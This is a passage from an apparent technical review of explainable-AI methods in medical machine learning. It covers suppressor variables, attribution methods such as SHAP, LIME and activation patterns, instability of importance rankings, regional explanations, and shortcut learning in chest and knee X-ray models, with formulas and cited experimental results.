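Suppressors can also come from biology or from the recording equipment. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A clinician who sees that sex received credit could wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations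 of Non-Linear Models*, mention a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. An explanation may highlight both regions, and a researcher could mistake the unaffected one for a site of the disease.

### Which methods credit a suppressor

The age example assumes that the model can remove the noise completely. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a more general case with two features:

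$$\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}z+\begin{pmatrix}\eta_1\\\eta_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $z$ is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. Only $x_1$ contains the disease signal. But if $c$ is not zero, $x_2$ reveals something about the noise in $x_1$. The best estimate of that noise is $(cs_1/s_2)\,x_2$, and the best classifier subtracts it. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the optimal weights are

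$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\frac{cs_1}{s_2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(cs_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise terms are uncorrelated or $x_1$ has no noise. It can also be larger than the informative feature's weight, and is about twice as large when $c=-0.8$, $s_1^2=1$ and $s_2^2=0.15$. This is partly because $x_2$ varies much less than $x_1$ in this case. The typical size of a marginal SHAP value, which accounts for this variation, is about 0.35 for the suppressor and 0.62 for the informative feature.

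The team worked out what common explanation methods do with this classifier. All of the following give the suppressor credit when $c$ is not zero:

| Method | What the suppressor receives |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Its weight, $w_2$ |
| LIME | A value roughly proportional to $w_2$ |
| Marginal SHAP | $w_2x_2$ |
| Integrated gradients, which add up gradients on a path from a baseline case to the patient | $w_2$ times the patient's distance from the baseline |
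| Partial dependence plot, which shows the average output at each value of a feature | A line with slope $w_2$ |
| Counterfactual explanation, the nearest case on the decision boundary | A changed value of $x_2$ |
| Permutation importance, the rise in error after shuffling a feature among patients | $2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$ |
| Pixel flipping, the rise in error after removing a feature | $\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$ |

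Conditional SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through a neural network, also credit the suppressor. A few methods give it zero credit, including the activation pattern described below. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues say these methods do so because they use correlations in the training data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because conditional SHAP uses those correlations too.

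Researchers commonly test an explanation's fidelity with pixel flipping, in which they remove the features it ranks highly and check whether the model gets worse. In the age example, removing age cuts accuracy from 100% to 69%, so an explanation that credits age passes. This shows that the model needs age, but it is no evidence that age is related to the disease.

### The statistical association property

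Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation must meet a further condition if people want to use it to check a model, make discoveries or choose treatments. A method has the statistical association property if

$$\text{it credits feature } x_j\;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are statistically dependent},$$

where $y$ is the outcome that the model predicts and the credit is large enough to be statistically significant. The property is a minimum requirement. A feature can be associated with a disease without causing it, and the model may not use every associated feature.

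A method with the statistical association property must give zero credit to features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with two independent features and an outcome equal to their product. If each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, neither is associated with the outcome alone, but together they determine it. A drug that helps carriers of a gene variant and harms everyone else by the same amount could produce this pattern. A doctor would want to know about both the drug and the variant, even though neither would receive credit.

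Martin and Haufe therefore propose a causal version of the Shapley value. It measures how much a feature tells us about the outcome when the other features in the comparison have values that someone has set, rather than observed:

$$E[Y\mid X_j,\mathrm{do}(S)]-E[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)].$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means that an intervention fixes the features in $S$, so their usual causes no longer affect them. If a doctor could set a patient's glucose to 125, the reading would no longer be evidence about diabetes, and what the patient ate for breakfast would not help explain it. Carbohydrates would therefore receive zero credit. On real data, ordinary Shapley values suggested that a high BMI lowers diabetes risk, and causal Shapley values reversed the sign.

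This version requires the analyst to know how the features cause one another. It also uses the outcome $Y$ where SHAP uses the model's output, so it describes the disease and would not reveal a faulty model.

### Activation patterns

A simpler remedy comes from brain imaging, where researchers had been reading the weights of linear models as maps of brain activity. The weights describe how to extract a signal from the measurements. The activation pattern describes how the measurements vary with the extracted signal, and for feature $j$ it is

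$$a_j=\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,f(x)).$$

In the age example, the model's output is $z$. Blood pressure gets $\mathrm{Cov}(z+a,z)=1$, and age gets $\mathrm{Cov}(a,z)=0$. In the Gaussian model, the suppressor gets

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,f)=w_1cs_1s_2+w_2s_2^2=\alpha cs_1s_2-\alpha cs_1s_2=0.$$

Age gets a value of zero only because the model removed the noise correctly. In a worse model that uses blood pressure alone, age gets $\mathrm{Cov}(a,z+a)=4$, although the model does not use age and age is still unrelated to the disease. That value can be useful because it shows that the model gives older patients higher scores even though they are no sicker. But it measures how the output varies with age, not whether the model uses age. Likewise, cystatin C in the previous section's kidney example would get an activation pattern of 0.8, although the model does not use it.

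The basic method also gives one value per feature for the whole dataset, so it cannot explain an individual patient's prediction, and it assumes linear relations. Gjølbye and colleagues designed PatternLocal to remove both limits. It fits a linear surrogate around one case, as LIME does. It then measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output across real training cases, giving more weight to those near the case being explained. In tests on images with known answers, PatternLocal usually credited irrelevant features less than other methods did, though simple edge detectors matched or beat it in one setting.

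PatternLocal needs enough representative training cases near each patient, which a small hospital or a rare disease may not provide. If the neighbourhood is very small, the result moves back towards the surrogate's weights and the suppressor regains its credit, because patients who are nearly identical on every feature have little shared variation to measure. The paper's mathematical example does not show this effect because it uses correlations from the whole population. Gjølbye and colleagues describe PatternLocal's maps as suggestive, not definitive.

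### The model does use the feature

Defenders of SHAP can reasonably reply that the model does subtract age, so an explanation that credits age is correct about the model. If a clerk mistakenly enters the average age for the older diseased patient, the score rises from 1 to 3, and the SHAP value of −2 accounts for exactly that change. This is consistent with Janzing and colleagues' argument for marginal SHAP. On this view, the explanation is wrong only if someone reads it as a statement about the disease.

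The reply also matters in practice, because a model's corrections can stop working. If Hospital B recalibrated its assay, the model would score every patient there 0.4 too low. If the age model were used at a hospital where most older patients take drugs that lower their blood pressure, it would subtract too much. An engineer needs to know about these dependencies in advance, but the activation pattern would not show them, because it assigns zero to both site code and age.

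Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" a feature in such cases. The age model's output is statistically independent of age because blood pressure also changes as real patients grow older, and the two effects cancel. Changing a patient's age alters the score only if someone edits the age field and leaves blood pressure unchanged. Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue that such artificial changes give limited insight into a model's behaviour in normal use. Their argument is fair for a model that stays in one stable setting, but typing errors, new assays and new hospitals break the usual links between features.

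The defenders seem to be right about the model. But they concede that a clinician cannot tell from an attribution whether a feature is related to the disease, and many clinicians will assume that a feature with credit is. Some may come to believe that age is protective. Others may know that age is irrelevant, take its credit as a sign of a bad model, and reject one that is always right. Clinical knowledge alone does not prevent the second mistake, because the reviewer also has to ask whether the feature could be correcting another measurement.

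The same caution applies to fairness checks. When sex receives credit, the model may be treating men and women differently for no good reason, or it may be removing a difference between the sexes that has nothing to do with the disease, which would make its scores fairer.

It is unclear how often suppressors distort explanations of real medical models. Wilming, Budding and colleagues say the size of the effect is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. They recommend that researchers run simulations in which the data are realistic for their own field and the features related to the outcome are known.

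### Would interpretable models avoid the problem?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that developers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may not match it, whereas a reader can inspect an interpretable model directly. Interpretable models include short decision trees, linear models and generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), additive models are interpretable because each component depends on a single feature. The pneumonia model that revealed the asthma pattern was an additive model.

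The age model has only two features, with weights of +1 and −1, so it can be read without SHAP. But a reader could still take the weight of −1 to mean that age protects against the disease. An additive model would plot the effect of age as a falling curve, which could be misread in the same way. Inspecting a model directly removes any doubt about whether an explanation matches the model, but it does not show why a feature improves the model's predictions.

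Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, confirm that both linear and additive models can credit suppressors. Their proposed correction, PatternGAM, takes the curve that the model learned for a feature and tests how well that curve predicts the outcome on its own. If the feature is a suppressor, the corrected curve is nearly flat. In a mortality model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, they found one feature that the model used although it was uninformative on its own. A second was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction. A third predicted mortality on its own, but the model did not use it.

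Haufe co-wrote most of the work on suppressors in explanations, so evidence from other groups is valuable. Lindborg, Schambach and colleagues found that dependence between features can severely impair the interpretability of additive models. They propose penalizing correlations between the model's transformed features during training. This should make the curves easier to read, but in the age example it would discourage the model from making a necessary correction for age.

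Interpretable models still have an advantage. A reader who sees that blood pressure and age have opposite weights has a fair chance of recognizing that the model is correcting for age, and Haufe and colleagues accept that models with fewer features leave fewer to investigate. A hospital using either kind of model can show each feature's attribution next to how strongly that feature, taken alone, is associated with the disease. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest combining these two kinds of evidence.

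| | Associated with the disease alone | Not associated alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses it** | Blood pressure in the age example | A suppressor, or a feature that matters only in combination |
| **Model does not use it** | A redundant test, such as cystatin C in the kidney example | An irrelevant feature |

A clinician's knowledge is most useful in the top right cell. The data may not show whether a feature corrects a measurement or interacts with another cause of the disease, but someone who knows how the assay works or how blood pressure changes with age can often tell.

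## How pooled summaries hide subgroups, and why importance rankings change

A feature that matters only in combination with another can disappear from an average over pooled patients. Importance rankings can also change from one analysis to the next, sometimes at random and sometimes because the patients or models really differ.

### An effect that cancels out

In the pneumonia model of the first section, risk rose with age among patients without cancer and fell with age among those with cancer. An invented model reduces this pattern to

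$$f=x\cdot g,$$

where $x$ is the patient's age in decades above or below the average, and $g$ is +1 for a patient without cancer and −1 for a patient with cancer. Suppose the two groups are equally large and have the same mix of ages. Each extra decade then raises the score by 1 in one group and lowers it by 1 in the other.

The partial dependence plot for age is flat because it shows the average output, in which the opposite effects of age in the two groups cancel. A reader would conclude that the model ignores age, although age affects the scores in both groups.

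SHAP attributes half of the effect to age. For a patient without cancer who is 20 years older than average, $x=2$, $g=+1$ and the output is 2. The expected output is 0 given age alone and 0 given group alone, so whichever feature is added second contributes the full 2. Averaged over the two orders, age and group get 1 each. If the background contains only patients without cancer, the group is the same for everyone, so age gets 2.

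Unequal groups make this worse for the smaller one. If 90% of the pooled patients do not have cancer, SHAP gives the following values for two patients who are both 20 years older than average:

| Patient | Output | Age, pooled | Group, pooled | Age, within own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without cancer | +2 | +1.8 | +0.2 | +2 |
| With cancer | −2 | −0.2 | −1.8 | −2 |

The patient with cancer would score 0 if they were of average age, yet age seems almost irrelevant to their low score and the cancer seems to account for it. The partial dependence plot now slopes upwards, which is the wrong direction for one patient in ten.

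These explanations can be repaired because cancer status is one of the model's inputs. If the records did not include it and the groups were equally large, the best possible model would predict 0 for everyone, and no explanation of that model could reveal the subgroups. Someone who knows the disease would have to suggest recording the missing variable.

### Splitting patients into regions

Regional explanations divide patients into groups within which a feature has roughly the same effect, and explain each group separately. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) finds these groups by looking for where explanation methods disagree. In the example with equal groups, age gets 0 from a method that considers it alone, 1 from SHAP, and 2 from a method that removes it from the complete record. These values differ only because the effect of age depends on cancer. The methods agree within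 each cancer group, so a split that makes them agree also removes the interaction.

The algorithm builds a decision tree, roughly as follows:

1. Choose two explanation methods and a sample of patients. Run the model on records that combine one patient's value for a feature with another patient's values for the rest.
2. For each feature, try splitting the patients at up to 39 cut-points, and measure how much the two methods disagree within each half.
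3. Keep the split that leaves the least total disagreement, and repeat the search within each half.
4. Stop at a set depth, or when a group would have fewer than 20 cases. Then undo any split that reduces the disagreement too little to justify an extra group.

The main test used hourly bicycle rental records. With at most two regions, 26–30% of the original disagreement between individual and average effect curves remained, and with at most eight, 3–4% remained. The algorithm can also look for regions where marginal and conditional explanations agree, but when it did, 11–16% of the disagreement between two kinds of average-effect plot remained with up to eight regions.

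Herbinger and colleagues also applied the method to 442 patients with diabetes, using a model that predicts how far the disease will progress in a year. Across all patients, body measurements (BMI and blood pressure) were slightly more important than laboratory markers. Among patients with a low BMI, laboratory markers were by far the most important feature group. The split itself explains part of this change. Patients selected for a low BMI differ less in BMI, so BMI can account for less of the difference between their predictions.

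Splitting the data into regions also makes the explanation harder to read. For a simulated robot arm with eight joint angles, the algorithm found eight regions, which gave the reader 64 curves instead of eight. Herbinger and colleagues say that the method works best when effects change abruptly. To see why, replace cancer in the example with a measurement $z$ spread evenly between −1 and +1, so that the effect of age changes gradually. Cutting $z$ into $k$ equal ranges leaves $1/k^2$ of the squared disagreement, so two regions leave 25% and ten leave 1%. In a small hospital's data, ten regions may each contain too few patients for a reliable explanation.

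Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, instead group patients for whom the same features matter. Their method, R-LOCO, builds on LOCO (leave out covariates), which measures a feature's importance by comparing a model's errors with those of a second model trained without that feature. R-LOCO calculates this difference for every feature and patient, then clusters the patients by these differences. Each patient's explanation is each feature's average importance within that patient's cluster.

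Amoukou and Brunel's simplest test model outputs $X_1+X_2$ if $X_6$ is at or below zero, and $X_3+X_4$ otherwise. When $X_6$ is at or below zero, $X_3$ has no effect on the output, but pooled SHAP still gives it an attribution equal to a quarter of its value, because it compares the case with a population in which $X_3$ often matters. Amoukou and Brunel count this as an error. Over 50 runs on each of three such models, they measured the share of each method's top-ranked features that appeared in the formula for the case being explained.

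| Test model | R-LOCO | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line effects | 97% | 53% | 41% |
| Some curved effects | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| Interactions within regions | 67% | 44% | 44% |

The scoring favors R-LOCO, since SHAP is meant to compare a case with a whole population, but it is still a reasonable test for a clinician who wants to know which measurements the model used for one patient. When the researchers supplied the true regions, the scores rose to 100%, 100% and 94%, so finding the regions is evidently the hard part.

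R-LOCO fails on the age example, as Amoukou and Brunel point out using an equivalent formula. If either age or cancer status is removed, the best prediction is 0 for everyone. Both features therefore get an importance of $x^2$ in both groups, and the clustering cannot separate the groups. Amoukou and Brunel propose adding the signed change in the prediction to the importance scores. This does not solve the problem if $x$ can be positive or negative, because a patient without cancer who is 20 years older than average and a patient with cancer who is 20 years younger than average both have an output of +2 and still receive identical scores. GRANITE would separate the groups with a single split on cancer.

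### Explaining the same model twice

Even if the model, patient and population stay the same, two runs of SHAP can rank the features differently. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call it explanation multiplicity when repeated runs of one procedure give substantially different explanations of the same case. They explained each case five times, with 100 randomly drawn background cases each time, and compared the top three features across runs. To judge whether a difference was large, they simulated how much rankings differ after randomly reshuffling a common order.

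For a transformer network, the top three features differed by more than this reference in 30% of comparisons on a diabetes dataset of 392 patients and 49% on a credit dataset of 45,000 people. The overall distance between the SHAP values almost never exceeded its own reference. Rankings can change even when the values barely do, because a tiny change is enough to reorder features with nearly equal values. Rankings were also unstable for high-confidence predictions.

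The diabetes result is less worrying than it sounds, because the leading feature kept first place in about 96–97% of the explanations and most of the changes were further down the list. The model has only eight features, so the software could evaluate all 256 subsets of them, and the changes probably came mainly from the random draw of background patients. With so few patients, an analyst could use the entire training set as the background.

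Using the full background can take a lot of computation for larger datasets, so analysts often summarize it by the centres of a few clusters. This made repeated runs agree more closely with each other, but often on a different ranking from the full background's. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed from the full background's top three by more than the reference in 89% of comparisons, compared with only 6% for randomly drawn backgrounds. An analyst who checked only whether the runs agreed would have chosen cluster centres, the worse method.

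Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with different random seeds. Retraining generally changed explanations more than repeating SHAP did on the two smaller datasets, including diabetes, but repeating SHAP generally changed them more on the two larger ones. Many clinical studies are small, so repeating SHAP on one model may miss most of the instability in their explanations.

### Training the model again

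In *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) used neural networks to predict coronary heart disease in 4,434 people from the Framingham Heart Study. The predictors were age, sex, cholesterol, BMI, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. They trained each network on a bootstrap sample, which draws people at random from the original data and can include the same person more than once. The two blood pressures were the most important predictors in one network but ranked at the bottom in some of the others.

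A clinician who saw only one of these rankings could conclude that blood pressure drives heart disease risk or that it hardly matters, depending on the ranking. Because the predictors overlap (blood pressure tends to rise with age, for example), networks can probably make similar predictions while relying on different predictors. But Matijevic and Yau do not report each network's accuracy, and some of the odd rankings may have come from less accurate networks.

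They propose training a single network whose predictions stay close to those of the bootstrap networks. On the Framingham data, this reduced the average distance to the bootstrap networks' median prediction from 0.088 to 0.057, with little change in AUC. They consider a single model easier to interpret than an ensemble whose members use the predictors differently. However, they did not test whether retraining the new network would produce the same ranking, and one model's ranking cannot show whether an equally good model would rank the predictors differently.

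Boosted trees may have an additional problem because they are trained in sequence, with each tree correcting the errors left by the previous ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this gives an advantage to whichever of two correlated features the model uses first. The first tree removes part of the signal that the features share, and what remains slightly favours the feature already in use. Over thousands of trees, importance builds up on that feature, although the other would have predicted almost as well.

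A simulation tested this using 50 features in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group. Stability was the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from repeated runs. One large model with about 15,000 trees reached 0.938, while averaging SHAP values over independently trained models with the same total number of trees reached 0.977. In a separate experiment, adding trees to a single model increasingly concentrated importance on one feature of a group, but spreading the trees over independent models did not.

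The difference was much larger on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell samples, in which radius, perimeter and area are nearly interchangeable. Choosing the best of 30 tuned models, as analysts commonly do, gave a stability of only 0.376, while averaging over independent models gave 0.925. All the runs used the same patients and changed only the random seeds, so neither figure includes the variation that a new sample of patients would add.

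An averaged ranking can be stable and still be wrong. In their simulations, Caraker and colleagues define the true importance as equal for all five features in a group, but they acknowledge that other definitions are valid. If a hospital's model relies on radius alone, an explanation that also credits perimeter and area misdescribes that model, though it may still help a researcher studying the tumour.

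### Using a different method

Researchers call conflicts between explanation methods the disagreement problem. These conflicts can occur without any randomness. In the age example, three methods assign age attributions of 0, 1 and 2 for the same patient, and all three calculations are correct.

Correlated features also make importance rankings conflict. In the bicycle data, Herbinger and colleagues compared permutation importance, which shuffles a feature freely, with conditional importance, which allows only values that fit the other features in the record. Permutation importance ranked "working day" second, while conditional importance gave it no importance. The model relied on this feature but could have learned the same thing from the day of the week and a holiday marker, which together determine whether a day is a working day.

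A medical record that contains both a diagnosis and the laboratory result that defines it could produce the same conflict. Averaging the two rankings would not help, because each has a different use. An engineer needs the first measure to learn what would happen if the diagnosis field were wrong, and a hospital needs the second to decide whether it can stop collecting the field.

### Moving to different patients

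In *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify people as cognitively normal, mildly impaired, or having Alzheimer's disease. They trained the models on ADNI, a multi-site research study, and tested them on OASIS-3, a separate study that mostly recruited people without dementia. In ADNI, 35% of the records came from normal participants and 19% from people with Alzheimer's. In OASIS-3, the shares were 78% and 5%.

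One of the models uses seven clinical and demographic features. The Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, was its most important feature in both studies, but the order of the other features within each diagnosis changed. The model's AUC fell from 0.879 to 0.798.

The researchers did not retrain the model on OASIS-3, so the new order does not mean that the model had learned a different rule. Average importance depends on the patients as well as the model. Even in a linear model, a feature with the same weight becomes less important in a cohort where it varies less. ADNI and OASIS-3 also recruited people differently, and OASIS-3 lacks several of ADNI's cognitive tests, so the team had to use features with close equivalents in both. Brima and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the changes to any one of these differences.

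The Mini-Mental score consistently ranks first, but this is also weak evidence that the model has captured the disease itself because, as the team notes, the score is closely related to how doctors make the diagnosis.

### What to average and what to report

To find out why a ranking changed, an analyst can vary one thing at a time and keep the rest fixed.

| What varies | What the change means | What to do |
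|---|---|---|
| The random draw of background patients | Noise in the calculation | Use a larger background or average several runs |
| The random seed used in training | An arbitrary choice between similar models | Average to study the disease, but not to explain one model already in use |
| The sample of training patients | Uncertainty from limited data | Report the spread as well as the average |
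| The explanation method | A different question | Choose the method that fits the question |
| The hospital or patient group | Possibly a real difference | Compare it with the noise, then report each group separately |

Caraker and colleagues separated two of these sources by combining seven simulated datasets with seven training seeds and calculating how much each contributed to the variation in importance. For the single best model, 41% of the variation came from the seeds and 38% from the data. After averaging over independent models, 16% came from the seeds and 74% from the data. Averaging removed much of the arbitrary variation, which made the differences between datasets easier to see.

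A team with pooled hospital data could make the same comparison between hospitals instead of simulated datasets. If blood pressure ranks second at one hospital and sixth at another, but moves by at most one place between random seeds, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Averaging the hospitals together would hide this difference. A clinician can help establish whether the hospitals treat different patients, prescribe differently or use different methods to measure blood pressure.

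### Explaining one ensemble or averaging many explanations

An analyst who has trained several models can average their explanations, or average their predictions and explain the ensemble. Both approaches give the same SHAP values for individual patients if the models use the same background data and output scale, since SHAP values average in the same way as the models' outputs. This weakens the objection that ensembles are hard to interpret, because the ensemble has one explanation for each prediction even if its members rely on different predictors.

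Whether we average models' predictions or their importance scores matters for measures based on a model's errors. Suppose one model overestimates a patient's value by 2 and another underestimates it by 2. Each has a squared error of 4, so their average squared error is 4, but their average prediction is exactly right. LOCO compares such errors between models with and without a feature, and *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that inaccurate models therefore distort its scores. Averaging many LOCO scores leaves this distortion in place, whereas averaging the models' predictions reduces it because the combined prediction is more accurate.

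In their simulations, explaining the ensemble gave more accurate importance scores for LOCO and for SAGE, which divides a model's predictive performance among its features by the Shapley rule. It made little difference for permutation and conditional importance, because these methods evaluate the same model before and after scrambling a feature, so much of the model's error cancels out.

Paillard and colleagues also predicted BMI from blood proteins in 46,382 UK Biobank participants. An ensemble of ten models explained 62% of the variation in BMI, while the individual models explained 54% on average. Two proteins involved in insulin regulation, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, stood out as important when the team explained the ensemble. When the team instead averaged the importance scores from the individual models, the error bars for these two proteins largely overlapped with zero. Both proteins have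 known links to body fat, which makes the ensemble's result plausible, but nobody knows the true importance of each protein in these data.

Caraker and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Paillard and colleagues, although Caraker and colleagues present theirs as a challenge to the advice to explain one large ensemble. The ensemble in their comparison was a boosted model whose 2,000 trees were trained in sequence, while Paillard and colleagues average models trained independently. If a hospital can afford it, the simplest solution is probably to train several models independently, use their average prediction in practice, and explain that average.

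### When methods agree

SHAP and integrated gradients ranked the clinical features almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 in ADNI and 0.96 in OASIS-3. Brima and colleagues regard such agreement as evidence that an explanation reflects more than a quirk of one method. That is fair, and agreement can help rule out a programming error or a badly chosen setting. But it was slightly higher in OASIS-3, where the model performed worse. The AUC of a version trained only to separate normal from mildly impaired people fell from 0.903 in ADNI to 0.563 in OASIS-3, close to guessing.

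Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients also share much of their arithmetic, and in a linear model they agree exactly if both use the average patient as the reference. Their agreement would not show that a feature is a suppressor, as age is in the blood pressure example.

Agreement between methods also does not guarantee fidelity to the model, which must be tested separately. In the cancer example, any two methods that consider features one at a time will assign age zero importance, although the model uses it. Regional explanations need particular care because their algorithms search for groups in which methods agree. After GRANITE split the bicycle data, both importance measures gave "working day" no importance within any region, but the algorithm had used that feature to define the regions.

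## Hospital, scanner and treatment traces, and whether heat maps reveal them

In the assay example, the hospital was one of the model's inputs, so an analyst could see it in the list of features. An X-ray has no field for the hospital, but it often contains traces of the hospital, scanner or treatment that a network can learn to use without anyone noticing. Experiments suggest that heat maps, which developers commonly rely on to reveal such shortcuts, help mainly when someone already suspects the specific shortcut involved.

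### When the hospital predicts the disease

A model can use traces of the hospital as a shortcut when a disease is more common at one hospital than at another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Part of this gap is probably due to differences between the patients, since most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The labelling may also contribute, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

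On such data, a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient does surprisingly well. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ the share of the other images that come from the NIH. If we compare a random pneumonia image with a random other image, the rule ranks them correctly with probability $ab$, and they tie if both come from the same hospital. Counting a tie as half gives

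$$\text{AUC}=ab+\tfrac12\bigl[a(1-b)+(1-a)b\bigr]=\frac{a+b}{2}.$$

In the test images, $a$ was about 0.92 and $b$ about 0.80, which gives 0.86. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled test images. On images from a single hospital, where knowing the hospital does not help, it reached only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied. The team trained a network on each set, then tested it on new images from the same two hospitals and on images from Indiana.

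| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the gap between the hospitals widened in either direction, the networks scored higher on images from the hospitals they were trained on and lower on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but it is hard to think of another explanation for the pattern.

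Networks can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it identified more than 99.9% of the images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of an image to mark left or right was a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency department scans without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, which the team noticed only after inspecting the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so training a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem.

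### Traces of data collection, treatment and suspicion

Early COVID-19 detectors were an extreme case because developers often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 positive images, gathered from publications and websites, and more than 112,000 NIH images. Networks trained on it lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Heat maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also side markers, arrows and image edges.

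Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut, because some traces are the same everywhere. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube and then miss newly arrived emergency patients who do not have one yet. A good average then conceals poor performance in a subgroup, a problem called hidden stratification that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined in a 2020 paper. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, and a network detects all 80 but only half of the other 20. It finds 90% of cases overall but only 50% of the untreated ones. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, such differences in performance can exceed 20%. The article recommends testing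 each relevant subgroup separately, which requires a record of who belongs to it.

Health records contain traces of what doctors suspected. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival. For 118 of the 174 tests in a further comparison, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did. A SHAP value for a blood test may therefore partly reflect the doctor's suspicion, as with blood urea nitrogen in the pneumonia records. Agniel and colleagues think this information can be useful if researchers model it explicitly. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* moves toward this with control analyses that measure how much the pattern of testing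 contributes to the predictions.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose targets that a knee X-ray should not reveal. As Medical Economics' *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer* reports, they used more than 25,000 knee X-rays from an arthritis study to train networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks succeeded. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* gives differences in equipment and clinic as examples of the patterns networks use in such cases, and adds that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove these patterns had little success, because the networks found others. Some of the signal may also have come from the patients' bodies, since a knee X-ray probably gives clues to sex, and men and women differ in how much beer they drink.

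### Finding a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

To test whether explanations reveal shortcuts, researchers need networks whose shortcuts they already know. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The hand X-ray task was to predict the stage of bone growth, and every image of a child before puberty received a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

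They then checked that each network relied on its shortcut. If $j$ is the class that had the cue in training, the network's score is

$$P\bigl(\text{prediction with the cue}=j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without the cue}\neq j\bigr).$$

This is the chance that adding the cue to an image changes the prediction to $j$. A network with a value above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut, and one with values below 0.1 for all three cues counted as normal.

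The team compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. These are the averages for the tag in the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, tagged images: similarity to a map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged images: similarity to a map that marks only the tag | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
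| Untagged images: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

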